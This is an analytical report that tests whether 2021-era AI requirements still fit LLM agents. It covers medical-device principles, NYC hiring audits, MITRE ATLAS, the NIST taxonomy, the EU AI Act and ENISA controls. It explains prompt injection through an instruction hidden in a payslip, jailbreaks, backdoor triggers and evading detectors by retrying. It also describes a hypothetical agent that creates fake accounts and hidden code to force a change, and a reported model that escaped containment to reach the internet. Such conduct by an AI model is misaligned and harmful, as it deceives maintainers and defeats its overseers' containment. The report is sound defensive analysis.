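By October 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had already addressed some of these problems in ten principles, which they issued jointly that month and which appear in the MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). The fourth requires training data to be independent of test data. The fifth concerns the reference standard, meaning the answers that testers treat as correct,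 such as experienced radiologists' diagnoses for a set of scans.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), to which all three countries belong, published its own version in January 2025. *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) describes the two sets as "practically identical". That is fair of the topics, because the forum kept all ten in the same order. However, a line-by-line comparison with *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (IMDRF, 2025) shows that the forum edited every principle and substantively changed six headings.

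| Principle | Heading | Main change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expertise | Changed | Makers must also understand the device's intended use well |
| 2. Engineering and security | Changed | Adds device design, usability, traceability and reproducibility |
| 3. Representative data | Changed | Adds location, medical condition and data for monitoring |
| 4. Independent test data | Same | External validation in proportion to risk |
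| 5. Reference standards | Changed | "Fit-for-purpose" replaces "best available methods", with a documented reason for the choice |
| 6. Model design | Changed | Covers the choice of model as well as its design |
| 7. People and AI together | Changed | No longer limited to devices with a "human in the loop"; adds overreliance, autonomy and foreseeable misuse |
| 8. Realistic testing | Same | Test plans must be methodologically as well as statistically sound |
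| 9. Information for users | Same | Adds benefits, risks and study methods |
| 10. Monitoring | Same | Monitoring in proportion to risk |

The changes to principles 1, 5, 6 and 7 seem the most important for LLMs. A company that builds a device on a bought model chooses the model but doesn't design it, and the 2025 wording of principle 6 requires the company to evaluate that choice. "Fit-for-purpose" also suits open-ended answers better, because there may be several defensible ways to mark them and the company now has to explain its choice of marking scheme.

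IMDRF may not have made these edits with LLMs in mind. None of the ten principles mentions generative AI, which appears only in the introduction. There, IMDRF warns that foundation models, the large models on which companies build products, may be outside the manufacturer's control. It adds that generative AI may pose "a more fundamental challenge" for demonstrating performance, and that measurement methods are still maturing.

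This matters most for principle 4. A manufacturer that trained its own scan reader could keep one hospital's patients out of the training data and test on them. If it buys an LLM instead, it may be unable to find out whether its test cases were in the training text. The manufacturer could still collect new cases after the model's release, so the principle is "kept with a new method". The other nine also still hold, partly because they are general. For example, they call for statistically sound testing but don't specify how many cases it needs or how accurate a device must be.

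IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft that builds on the principles, has an appendix with examples of common evaluation metrics.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City took a different approach to bias by prescribing an exact formula. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, requires that an independent auditor has audited a hiring tool for bias within the past year and that the employer publishes a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) added the formula in a rule that took effect in July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) reproduces both the law and the rule.

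Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is

$$\frac{24/80}{40/100}=\frac{0.30}{0.40}=0.75$$

The 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. New York's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

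The ratio is also uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for these figures runs from about 0.50 to 1.13, so the result is compatible with a tool that treats men and women equally. The uncertainty is greater for small groups. In the city's own example of an audit, the ratio for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men depends on four people, three of whom scored above the median. If one of those three had scored below it, the group's ratio would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.67. The rule lets an auditor leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but this exclusion did not cover the four men, who were 2.4% of the 168 people in the example.

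The formula has outlasted several generations of hiring software because it uses only counts of people and decisions. An employer could replace a keyword filter with logistic regression, and then with an LLM, and the auditor would fill in the same table each time. An LLM might rank the same candidates differently tomorrow, but this doesn't matter because the audit normally uses the decisions that candidates actually received. The formula is "kept" by the audit's criteria, although it still has its old weakness with pooled data.

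The formula still applies when the model changes, but the audits are narrow. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, points out that these "bias audits" measure only disparate impact, and only by race and gender. A tool that chose candidates at random would get a ratio close to 1 in a large enough sample, though it would be useless for hiring. Each result also applies only to the model tested. If a supplier replaces the LLM inside a screening tool in March, an audit from January describes the old model. The law requires a new audit every year, but it doesn't specify whether a tool with a new model counts as the same tool.

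Whether the law covers an LLM depends largely on the term "simplified output". The City of New York defines this as a prediction or classification, which may be a score, tag, recommendation or ranking, and gives the example of a list of candidates ordered by how well their cover letters match the job description. The law therefore appears to cover an LLM that ranks applicants or recommends whom to interview.

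It is less clear whether the rule covers an LLM that writes a paragraph summarizing each applicant. The rule exempts tools that translate or transcribe existing text, and a summary is neither a translation nor a transcript. But "ten years in retail, two as a manager" isn't obviously a prediction or classification either. If the LLM added "strong candidate", it would be classifying the applicant, but an employer could remove those words and keep a summary that led recruiters to the same conclusion.

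Even a tool that gives a clear score may fall outside the law, because the city counts a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gave an LLM's score and an interview equal weight would meet none of these conditions. This gap predates LLMs and exists for any scoring model. The definition is "kept" for LLMs that score or rank, but it would need amending to cover summaries that influence an employer's decision.

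The city has struggled to enforce even the clear parts of the law. The New York State Comptroller examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded in December 2025 that it was "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, auditors' independence, data and methods, and publication. The law's exact formula did little to help DCWP notice an auditor's conflict of interest or a missing web page.

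The 17 are only potential violations. The comparison covers only companies that had published an audit, so it doesn't show how many others should have published one. DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those companies, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of bias audits and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. That may change under its current commissioner, Sam Levine. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* advised companies to expect DCWP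 to enforce more aggressively across its work, with more money and staff.

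## Lists of attacks

Unlike New York's bias audits, which look for unfair results that may be unintentional, security requirements address deliberate attacks, such as using a doctored payslip to get a loan. The people who apply these requirements need to know which attacks to expect, and many rely on a published catalogue. Such a catalogue consists almost entirely of named techniques, so new technology could be expected to make it outdated faster than any other kind of requirement.

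### From the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020, with contributions from 11 organisations including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The matrix's layout comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on computer networks, so that security analysts would not have to learn a new system. It groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at each stage. *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, the project's documentation, applies these tactics to the machine-learning part of a company's network, so "persistence" means keeping access to that part.

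Microsoft and MITRE started the matrix with attacks they had vetted as effective against machine-learning systems in production. They listed ordinary methods such as phishing alongside the machine-learning ones because Microsoft had found that attackers combine the two.

In June 2021 the matrix became MITRE ATLAS, which launched with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, has 66 techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025), and the May 2026 data has 101 (MITRE, 2026). The catalogue therefore gained 36 techniques in just over four years and then 35 in eight months.

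Part of that acceleration probably comes from extra effort by contributors. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 companies, including JPMorganChase and Lloyds Banking Group. The project helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and made it easier for outsiders to propose entries.

Many of the additions concern agents. Version 5.0.0 added entries for poisoning an agent's memory, stealing passwords from its configuration, and using its tools to send data out. The bank's scoring model has no comparable memory, but a forged letter might leave a false note in the loan agent's memory that affects the next customer's application.

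### How the 2021 entries have aged

The July 2026 data file for MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) gives every technique a creation date and labels it as relevant to predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or "enterprise" systems, meaning a company's ordinary computers and staff. It dates 31 techniques to May 2021, and the June 2021 release contained 30. These are probably mostly the same entries, but the dates are not fully reliable, because the file also dates 28 sub-techniques to May 2021 and the release had only 17.

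MITRE labels 21 of the 31 as relevant to all three kinds of AI. It labels seven, such as searching the target's website for technical details, as enterprise only. The remaining three are predictive only: evading a model, crafting adversarial data, and discovering which categories a model can recognise.

The table uses these labels as a rough substitute for verdicts on the chatbot and the agent. MITRE does not publish such rates. The second row counts the enterprise entries as still applying, because an attacker can read the bank's website whichever model the bank uses.

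| Which 2021 entries hold | Number | Survival rate | Coverage of the 66 techniques in September 2025 | Coverage of the 101 techniques in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those labelled for generative and agentic AI | 21 | 68% | 32% | 21% |
| The same, plus enterprise entries | 28 | 90% | 42% | 28% |

On the broader count, nine in ten of the old entries are still useful, but they cover just 28% of the current catalogue, down from 42% eight months earlier. Coverage fell only because the catalogue grew.

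Imports from ATT&CK raise the survival rate only slightly, but they make the catalogue look more prescient about AI than it was. MITRE took 14 of the 16 tactics in the 2021 release from ATT&CK, along with several techniques. A method of scouting a company, for example, is likely to keep working after the company adopts an LLM. Six of the 31 techniques dated May 2021 now carry a cross-reference to ATT&CK. Removing those six and all enterprise-only entries leaves 22 techniques, of which 19 (86%) still apply. The borrowing now goes both ways, since MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced AI-focused techniques in the October 2026 version of ATT&CK.

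A bigger problem is that MITRE edits old entries. It modified all 31 in May or July 2026. The entry for flooding a system with junk data, dated 2021, now includes swamping an agent with actions that a person has to approve. The entry for running up a victim's computing bill now includes getting an agent to make expensive tool calls. An auditor with the original wording might classify some entries as "amended", so 90% is best treated as an upper limit.

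MITRE rates the evidence for each technique as "feasible" (shown in research), "demonstrated" (shown in a realistic exercise) or "realized" (used by an attacker in a real incident). Of the 31 techniques dated May 2021, it rates 17 as realized, including evasion, and only three as feasible.

### What NIST carried over

NIST published a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in October 2019. The draft grouped techniques mainly into poisoning, evasion and "oracle" attacks, in which someone queries a model to learn about it or its training data. The 2023 edition of the taxonomy, AI 100-2, came out in January 2024 and separated predictive from generative AI. It added abuse, in which an attacker turns a system to their own purposes, and included prompt injection. The 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues keeps the division and adds less than a page on the security of agents.

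The index to the 2025 edition has 15 entries for predictive AI and 13 for generative AI, after removing repeats. Readers can use it to count the attacks that appear under both.

| Where the attack appears | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Both lists (5) | Data poisoning, backdoor poisoning, targeted poisoning, membership inference, model poisoning through the supply chain |
| Predictive AI only (10) | Evasion, black-box evasion, clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoors, energy-latency attacks, model extraction, reconstruction, property inference, two further kinds of model poisoning |
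| Generative AI only (8) | Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, misaligned outputs, prompt extraction, leaks from user interactions, training data attacks, data extraction, compromise of connected resources |

Membership inference, for example, means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. An attacker could try this on the bank's scoring model or on an LLM the bank had trained further on customer letters.

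If NIST's predictive list stands in for the old requirements, 5 of its 15 entries survive (33%), and they cover 5 of the 13 current requirements (38%). The survival rate is far lower than for ATLAS, largely because NIST mainly lists attacks, while many ATLAS techniques are preparatory steps that apply to most models, such as gaining access to a model or testing the attack on a copy.

NIST and MITRE also classify some attacks differently. In NIST's list, Vassilev and colleagues put model extraction, in which someone copies a model by querying it repeatedly, only under predictive AI. MITRE labels it as relevant to generative and agentic AI too, and rates it as realized. MITRE gives the same three labels to reconstructing training data and to sending queries that consume unusual amounts of computing power. Accepting MITRE's labels for all three attacks would raise the survival rate for NIST's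 list from 33% to 53%.

NIST's broad categories have lasted much better than its named attacks. Its categories for predictive AI are availability violations, integrity violations, privacy violations and supply chain attacks. The generative AI list includes all four and adds only misuse. A bank that wrote "protect the integrity of the model's outputs" in 2021 would still have a relevant requirement, but it would not have learned from it that a payslip can contain instructions to the model.

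### Why prompt injection is not evasion

In the classic form of evasion, an attacker starts with an input *x* that a model would classify correctly as *y*. The attacker then looks for a small change *δ* that makes the model get it wrong:

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

The limit *ε* keeps the change small enough that a person would still see the same thing. A tester can therefore choose a limit, search for changes within it, and report how often the model fails.

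Prompt injection has no equivalent of *x*, *y* or *ε*. An attacker can add a page of plain English to a payslip or write the document from scratch, and there is no correct class for the agent to miss. The agent may read every word accurately and carry out the hidden instruction competently, as its developers trained it to do with instructions. The result is wrong because the instruction came from somebody with no authority to give it.

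The model has no reliable way to tell who gave an instruction, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens. If the bank's instructions are the tokens *s* and the payslip is the tokens *d*, the model calculates

$$p(\text{output}\mid s_1,\dots,s_m,d_1,\dots,d_n)$$

Developers can mark where the payslip begins and train the model to treat what follows as data. The model then tends to ignore instructions in the payslip, but an attacker can try to overcome that tendency. Ordinary software can be protected more reliably. In a database attack called SQL injection, someone types commands into a field meant for data, and programmers can prevent the attack by sending the program's own commands separately from the data.

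The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that current LLMs do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. It advised organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead. A different model design might make full prevention possible. For now, a requirement to "prevent prompt injection" would fail the feasibility test, but a requirement to limit what an injected instruction can do could pass.

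Knowledge about evasion from predictive models is still somewhat useful. MITRE's entry on jailbreaks, which are attempts to override an LLM's safeguards, describes automated methods that search for effective strings of tokens, much as older methods searched for effective changes to an image. MITRE defines adversarial data as modified inputs that cause the effect an adversary wants. Read literally, this definition also covers prompt injection, but MITRE labels the entry as predictive only.

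MITRE added prompt injection to ATLAS in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. MITRE based that year's additions on incidents that users and researchers had discovered. In one, a malicious website could take control of a ChatGPT session through a plugin and extract the conversation history.

ATLAS now divides prompt injection into direct, indirect and triggered forms, depending on whether the attacker types the text, plants it in a document or sets it to take effect after some event. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) counts prompt injection among the areas that ATLAS covers best. But *SoK* (2026), which tries to break prompt injection into its components, classifies all three forms as delivery channels and describes the range of possible attacks as "unbounded". A bank could test one example of each form, and so cover all three ATLAS categories, and still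 know little about how its agent would handle a differently worded attack.

### The list in Article 15(5)

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

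The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act named only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. Legislators extended the list before adopting the Act in June 2024 but did not add prompt injection, which had been in ATLAS for more than seven months.

A provider could try to fit prompt injection under adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". An agent that emails a customer's payslips to a stranger has made a mistake in the everyday sense but may not have made one in the technical sense, and the words "model evasion" beside the description suggest that the technical sense is meant. "Model flaws" could include the lack of a boundary between instructions and data, but the term is broad enough to include nearly anything.

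The general duty is much clearer. Someone who hides an instruction in a payslip is trying to alter the agent's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability, whatever the attack is called. Customers who type such an instruction themselves are a harder case, because the bank has authorised them to use the agent. That authorisation probably does not extend to changing how the agent works.

The general duty is therefore "kept", and the list is "amended" because it needs one more attack. The omission may matter little in court, since the list does not claim to be complete, but it could matter more if a company based its test plan on only the five named items. The duty to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks helps here, because a provider that cannot prevent every injection can still detect some and limit the damage from others.

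Like the accuracy requirement in Article 15, the general duty is hard for an outsider to check, because it does not specify how resilient a system must be. A detailed list of attacks helps only if somebody decides what evidence counts for each one. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, tried to make those decisions for ATLAS. They scored the visible controls of five open-source projects from 0 to 3 and wrote rules that turn the scores into a feasibility level for each attack.

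They then raised some of the controls to the top score and repeated the assessment. For KServe, a project for running AI models, the number of techniques at the lowest feasibility level rose from two to nine. The most feasible techniques remained just as feasible because they depended on controls that had not been raised. Auditors who gave the same scores would always get the same result, which is an improvement on a checklist. But the scores come from records such as configuration files and scan reports, and Huang and colleagues warn that feasibility is not the probability of an attack. Their method can establish that a bank has a control in place, but not how well it would stop an attack on the loan agent.

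### When the system itself does the harm

All these catalogues treat a person as responsible for the harm. The description of nearly every technique in ATLAS begins with what "adversaries may" do. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. ENISA's 2021 report also covered human error, so a list from that period could include an employee misconfiguring a model. None of the catalogues covers a system that takes harmful action in pursuit of its task without anyone having attacked or misconfigured it.

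Suppose the bank's website relies on free software that a volunteer maintains, and the bank's programmers tell an agent to get a change accepted into it. The volunteer refuses. The agent then creates fake accounts to pressure the volunteer, and submits a second contribution with hidden code that makes the change anyway.

The programmers did not forbid false accounts or hidden code, but nobody can list every method that an agent should not use. Giving a human colleague the same instruction would not have been a mistake, so it is hard to call this human error.

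The old catalogues work reasonably well for the software project. Malicious code from an unknown contributor is a supply-chain threat, and the maintainer can handle it the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. But the catalogues have no suitable entry for the bank, which was running the agent, because no outsider had poisoned the model, altered its input or stolen its password. NIST's generative list does include "misaligned outputs", but as the result of an attack. Article 15(5) has the same limitation because it is about third parties, though Article 15(4) separately requires resilience to errors and faults within the system.

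One defence of the catalogues is that they were only meant to cover attacks. Huang and colleagues treat security, which concerns deliberate attacks, and safety, which concerns unintended failures, as distinct kinds of risk that need different assessments. This division is sensible if someone is responsible for each. At a US bank, however, the security team might find nothing in ATLAS about an agent that misbehaves unprompted, while the model risk team works from guidance that excludes agents.

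The agent also complicates the division because its behaviour can look like a deliberate attack, with false identities and malicious code, even when nobody at the bank intended it. US security agencies have begun to treat such behaviour as their responsibility. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for handling incidents with rogue agents.

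The verdict on harmful action by the system itself is "missing". Adding one more attack to a catalogue would not be enough, because the entries describe an attacker's goals, knowledge and access. For an agent that acts harmfully on its own, the bank has to start from the agent's permissions and work out what it could do with them. Technical limits on the agent's tools would help, as they do against prompt injection, but a filter that removes hidden instructions from documents is useless if the harmful plan did not come from a document.

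## An audit of 37 security controls from 2021

ENISA's 2021 report follows its list of threats with 37 security controls: 11 organisational, 10 technical (counting two sub-controls) and 16 specific to machine learning. The list is a good subject for a complete audit because it ranges from ordinary office rules to techniques from research papers.

The audit applies each control to two firms, a developer and a bank. The developer trains an LLM from scratch, runs it as an agent in its own offices and sells access to it for many tasks. The bank buys that access for its loan agent and never sees the model's parameters or training data.

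ENISA's three groups don't reliably show how a control is worded. The machine-learning group includes awareness training, which is a process, and the organisational group includes role-based access, which is a named technique. The tables below therefore label the wording separately. Five controls require a firm to comply with existing policies or requirements. The tables label these as process-based because they don't specify how secure the result must be, though another coder could defend labelling them outcome-based.

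ENISA describes adversarial examples as inputs with small changes that cause large errors, a definition that leaves out hostile instructions in plain English. As with the US definition of a model, it is better to record this fault once, before the audit, and then test the controls as if the term covered both kinds of input.

The labels and verdicts are judgements, with reasons beside them, and no second coder has checked them. They produce this tally:

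| Verdict | Developer | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 12 | 8 |
| Kept with a new method | 13 | 17 |
| Amended | 10 | 6 |
| Failed | 2 | 6 |
| Survival rate | 25 of 37 (68%) | 25 of 37 (68%) |
| Survival rate, counting amended controls | 35 of 37 (95%) | 31 of 37 (84%) |

The two firms' survival rates are equal by coincidence. Twenty-two controls hold for both. Three more hold only for the developer, which can work on the training data, and another three hold only for the bank, mostly because it knows what the model is for.

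| Controls | Number | Hold for the developer | Hold for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Technical | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Specific to machine learning | 16 | 7 | 8 |
| Process-based | 19 | 19 | 18 |
| Outcome-based | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Technique-specific | 12 | 6 | 4 |

Process-based controls lasted best, though some of them, such as following the firm's general security policies, could hardly fail.

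A few judgment calls affect the rates. Adversarial training, changes to inputs and detection of hostile inputs all count as holding for the developer, although they only reduce the number of successful attacks. Under a stricter standard, the developer's rate would fall to 22 of 37, or 59%. The bank doesn't train its model, so only the last two controls count as holding for it, and its rate would fall to 62% under the same standard.

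### What the agent can reach

In the tables, "new method" is short for "kept with a new method".

| Organisational control | Wording | Developer | Bank | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant access by role, with least privilege | Technique | Amended | Amended | Covers people's access to the model but not the model's access to other systems |
| Document the project | Process | Kept | New method | The bank needs the developer's documents for the model itself |
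| Assess applicable laws | Process | Kept | Kept | The task is the same for any software |
| Meet data security requirements | Process | Kept | New method | Customers' data leave the bank in prompts |
| Follow identity and access policies | Process | New method | New method | An agent needs an account of its own |
| Follow protection policies and join security operations | Process | Kept | Kept | Patches and backups work as before |
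| Follow general security policies | Process | Kept | Kept | Applies to any application |
| Join incident detection and response | Process | New method | New method | Logs have to include prompts and actions |
| Join asset management | Process | New method | New method | Prompts, tools and connections are assets too |
| Join the resilience strategy | Process | Kept | New method | The bank has to plan for losing its supplier |
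| Add machine learning to security policies | Process | Kept | Kept | The firm can add LLMs to the same policies |

Least privilege means giving each user only the access they need. ENISA's example is an end user who can submit inputs to a model but can't reach its configuration. The control restricts people's access to the model, which was enough for a scoring model that couldn't act on other systems. The loan agent has its own access rights. It opens customers' folders, fills in forms and perhaps sends email, and ENISA's control doesn't cover any of this.

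Roles also give an agent more access than it needs for each task. Suppose the bank has 10,000 applicants and gives the agent the role of "loan assistant", which lets it open any applicant's folder. The agent needs that access over a month, but it needs only one folder for each application. If an instruction hidden in a payslip takes control of the agent, the role exposes all 10,000 folders, while a permission for one folder that expires with the application exposes only that folder. The narrower permission limits the damage even if the model fails to resist the attack, though it doesn't make the attack less likely to succeed.

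ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, includes the missing half of the control in its standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, the standard requires firms to grant it permissions only "as required for functionality" and to assess the risk.

A firm could still miss the danger if it applied that rule to each permission separately. The loan agent needs to read private documents and send messages to customers. Each permission is reasonable, but together they allow the agent to send one customer's bank statements to another. The bank has to assess the permissions together. It could also have ordinary software set the recipient, so that messages about an application can go only to the applicant.

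The asset inventory needs less work. ENISA wants firms to list their machine-learning assets, identify the owners and classify the information. For the scoring model, the list might contain a model file, a set of past loans and a server. For the loan agent, it should include the model's version, the bank's standing instructions, the product documents, the agent's memory, and every tool and account it can use.

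ETSI's version adds "interdependencies/connectivity", which is useful for agents. An inventory that lists the customer folders and the email tool separately doesn't show that the agent can copy from one to the other.

### Components and test environments

| Technical control | Wording | Developer | Bank | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the model's exposure | Process | Kept | Kept | Both firms can find out who else can study the model |
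| Check components for vulnerabilities | Process | New method | New method | People can review code, but they have to test a model |
| Conduct a risk analysis | Process | New method | New method | Has to cover what the agent can do as well as what attackers want |
| Control all data the model uses | Process | New method | Amended | The developer can filter its data; the bank controls only its own documents |
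| Sub-control: use reliable sources | Outcome | Amended | New method | The developer cannot vouch for the open web; the bank can vet its supplier |
| Sub-control: clean suspicious samples from training data | Technique | New method | Failed | The developer can filter automatically; the bank has no training data |
| Monitor indicators of proper functioning | Process | New method | New method | Needs indicators for text and actions |
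| Protect test environments | Outcome | Amended | Amended | Protects the data inside but does not contain the model |
| Meet third parties' security requirements | Process | Kept | Kept | Contracts and reviews also work for model suppliers |
| Build security into projects | Process | New method | Kept | The developer needs checks during training, before any release |

ENISA suggests checking components through code reviews or searches for publicly known vulnerabilities. These methods still work for the open-source library that connects the agent to its tools, but not for the LLM, which consists of billions of numbers and contains no code that a reviewer could recognise as malicious.

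ETSI requires developers to release cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash confirms that a firm has the file the developer released, but it doesn't prove that the developer's training data were clean. The bank can't check a hash because it reaches the model through the supplier's interface and doesn't have the file.

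ETSI also requires firms to rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use. The bank can do this, and it is the better substitute for a code review. But it will probably not expose a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't try every phrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, three-token phrases.

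ENISA was worried about the data in test environments, so it wanted firms to secure each environment according to how sensitive its data was. A test environment should have the same protection as production unless the firm had removed the sensitive details. This rule suits a bank that copies real loan records to a test server.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. The environment had failed to contain the model, so better data protection would not have prevented this.

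OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) described the change as a response to a series of incidents. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. Cutting the connection beforehand is the stronger protection, because an agent making two requests a second could make another 70 in those 35 seconds.

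The bank also needs containment, on a smaller scale. If staff test the loan agent on 500 invented applicants but leave it connected to the real email system, 500 messages may go to whoever owns the applicants' email addresses. So the control needs amending for both firms. ETSI requires dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical controls that ensure separation and least privilege. "Separation" could include keeping a model inside its environment, although ETSI's stated reason is that non-public training data should stay there.

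The pause also affects the verdict on building security into projects. ENISA's list of checks includes a security audit or penetration test before production, but OpenAI's model had reached the internet during research. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from feedback on what it does. The company treats a full safety case as a goal. ENISA's control still applies, but developers have to start the checks much earlier.

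### Training against attacks

| Machine-learning control | Wording | Developer | Bank | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add adversarial examples to training data | Technique | New method | Failed | The developer can train on known attacks; the bank does not train the model |
| Modify inputs | Technique | New method | New method | Random noise could corrupt a payslip, but firms can rephrase or mark text |
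| Build explainable models | Outcome | Amended | Amended | Firms can make outputs easier to assess but cannot make an LLM simple |
| Choose a more resilient model design | Outcome | Amended | Amended | Protection has to come from the whole system |
| Enlarge the training data | Technique | Failed | Failed | More data does not reliably dilute poison |
| Ensure that models are unbiased | Outcome | Amended | New method | The bank has a task on which to compare groups; the developer has too many |
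| Respect differential privacy | Technique | Amended | Failed | The developer has to define one "record"; the bank does not train the model |
| Make the model resilient to its environment | Outcome | Amended | New method | The bank can test real conditions; the developer does not know them all |
| Maintain security over time | Process | Kept | New method | The bank has to retest when its supplier changes the model |
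| Detect adversarial inputs | Technique | New method | New method | A separate classifier can flag some hostile text |
| Include machine learning in awareness training | Process | Kept | Kept | The same courses can cover new attacks |
| Check the finished model for poisoning | Technique | Amended | Amended | Tests can find suspicious behaviour but cannot rule out a hidden trigger |
| Reduce information about the model | Technique | Kept | New method | The developer can hide parameters; the bank can hide only its prompts and tools |
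| Reduce information in the model's output | Technique | New method | New method | Firms can withhold token probabilities, but the text remains |
| Use federated learning | Technique | Amended | Failed | Suits private training data; does not protect what the bank sends in prompts |
| Use less easily transferable models | Technique | Failed | Failed | An attacker can practise on the same LLM, so no transfer is necessary |

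Adversarial training has a precise form for a classifier. A developer takes an example *x* with the correct answer *y*, searches for the small change *δ* that makes the error *L* as large as possible, and then adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to reduce that error:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\right]$$

For the scoring model, the search might find the trick of moving a small debt between categories. The developer then trains the model on such cases until the trick stops working.

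The inner search fails with an LLM. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that nobody can set a meaningful limit on the attacks or formally measure whether an answer is "harmful". Text also comes in separate tokens, so a program can't adjust an attack in tiny steps as it can with an image's pixels. *Position* reports that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. Developers therefore train mainly on attacks already discovered, which may not prepare the model for new ones.

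The control still holds for the developer, because ENISA promised only that training would make a model "more resilient". In a position paper that draws on other researchers' experiments, Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see little improvement in the worst case. They also present the opposing view that the field looks less successful because it has moved from artificial puzzles to real security problems. This view seems partly right, but a bank choosing a defence still needs to know how well it works.

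### Measuring a defence with a similar filter

A defence is harder to evaluate on a chatbot than on a scoring model, because someone has to decide which answers are harmful. Researchers often use another LLM for this, and Rando and colleagues warn that it may miss the same harmful answers as the defence.

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 hostile prompts and the undefended chatbot gives 200 harmful answers, of which the grader recognises 160. The bank then adds a filter based on a similar model, and the filter blocks the same 160. The grader now reports a harmful answer rate of zero, but the true rate is 4%, because the other 40 harmful answers still get through.

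Some graders count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the content is harmless. A defence can also score perfectly by making the chatbot refuse everything. Outsiders have trouble repeating a test because suppliers don't always report updates to closed models, so last month's result may describe a different system.

Agents are easier to test in one respect. Rando and colleagues note that a prompt injection often has a clear goal, such as getting an agent to send an email, so a tester can check directly whether that happened. The bank should therefore test its loan agent by checking what it does in a contained copy of the real system, instead of using a second model to rate whether its answers look safe.

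### Detectors and defensive distillation

ENISA recommends tools that detect adversarial inputs and gives the example of an extra subnetwork inside the main neural network. Only the developer could build that subnetwork, but the bank can pass each document through a separate classifier before the agent reads it.

When attacks are rare, even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms, and staff would soon stop reading its alerts carefully. Suppose the agent reads 100,000 documents a month and ten contain hostile instructions. A detector that catches 95% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 1,010 documents, and fewer than one in a hundred of those will be hostile.

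An attacker can also try again. If each attempt independently had a 95% chance of detection, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts got through would be

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

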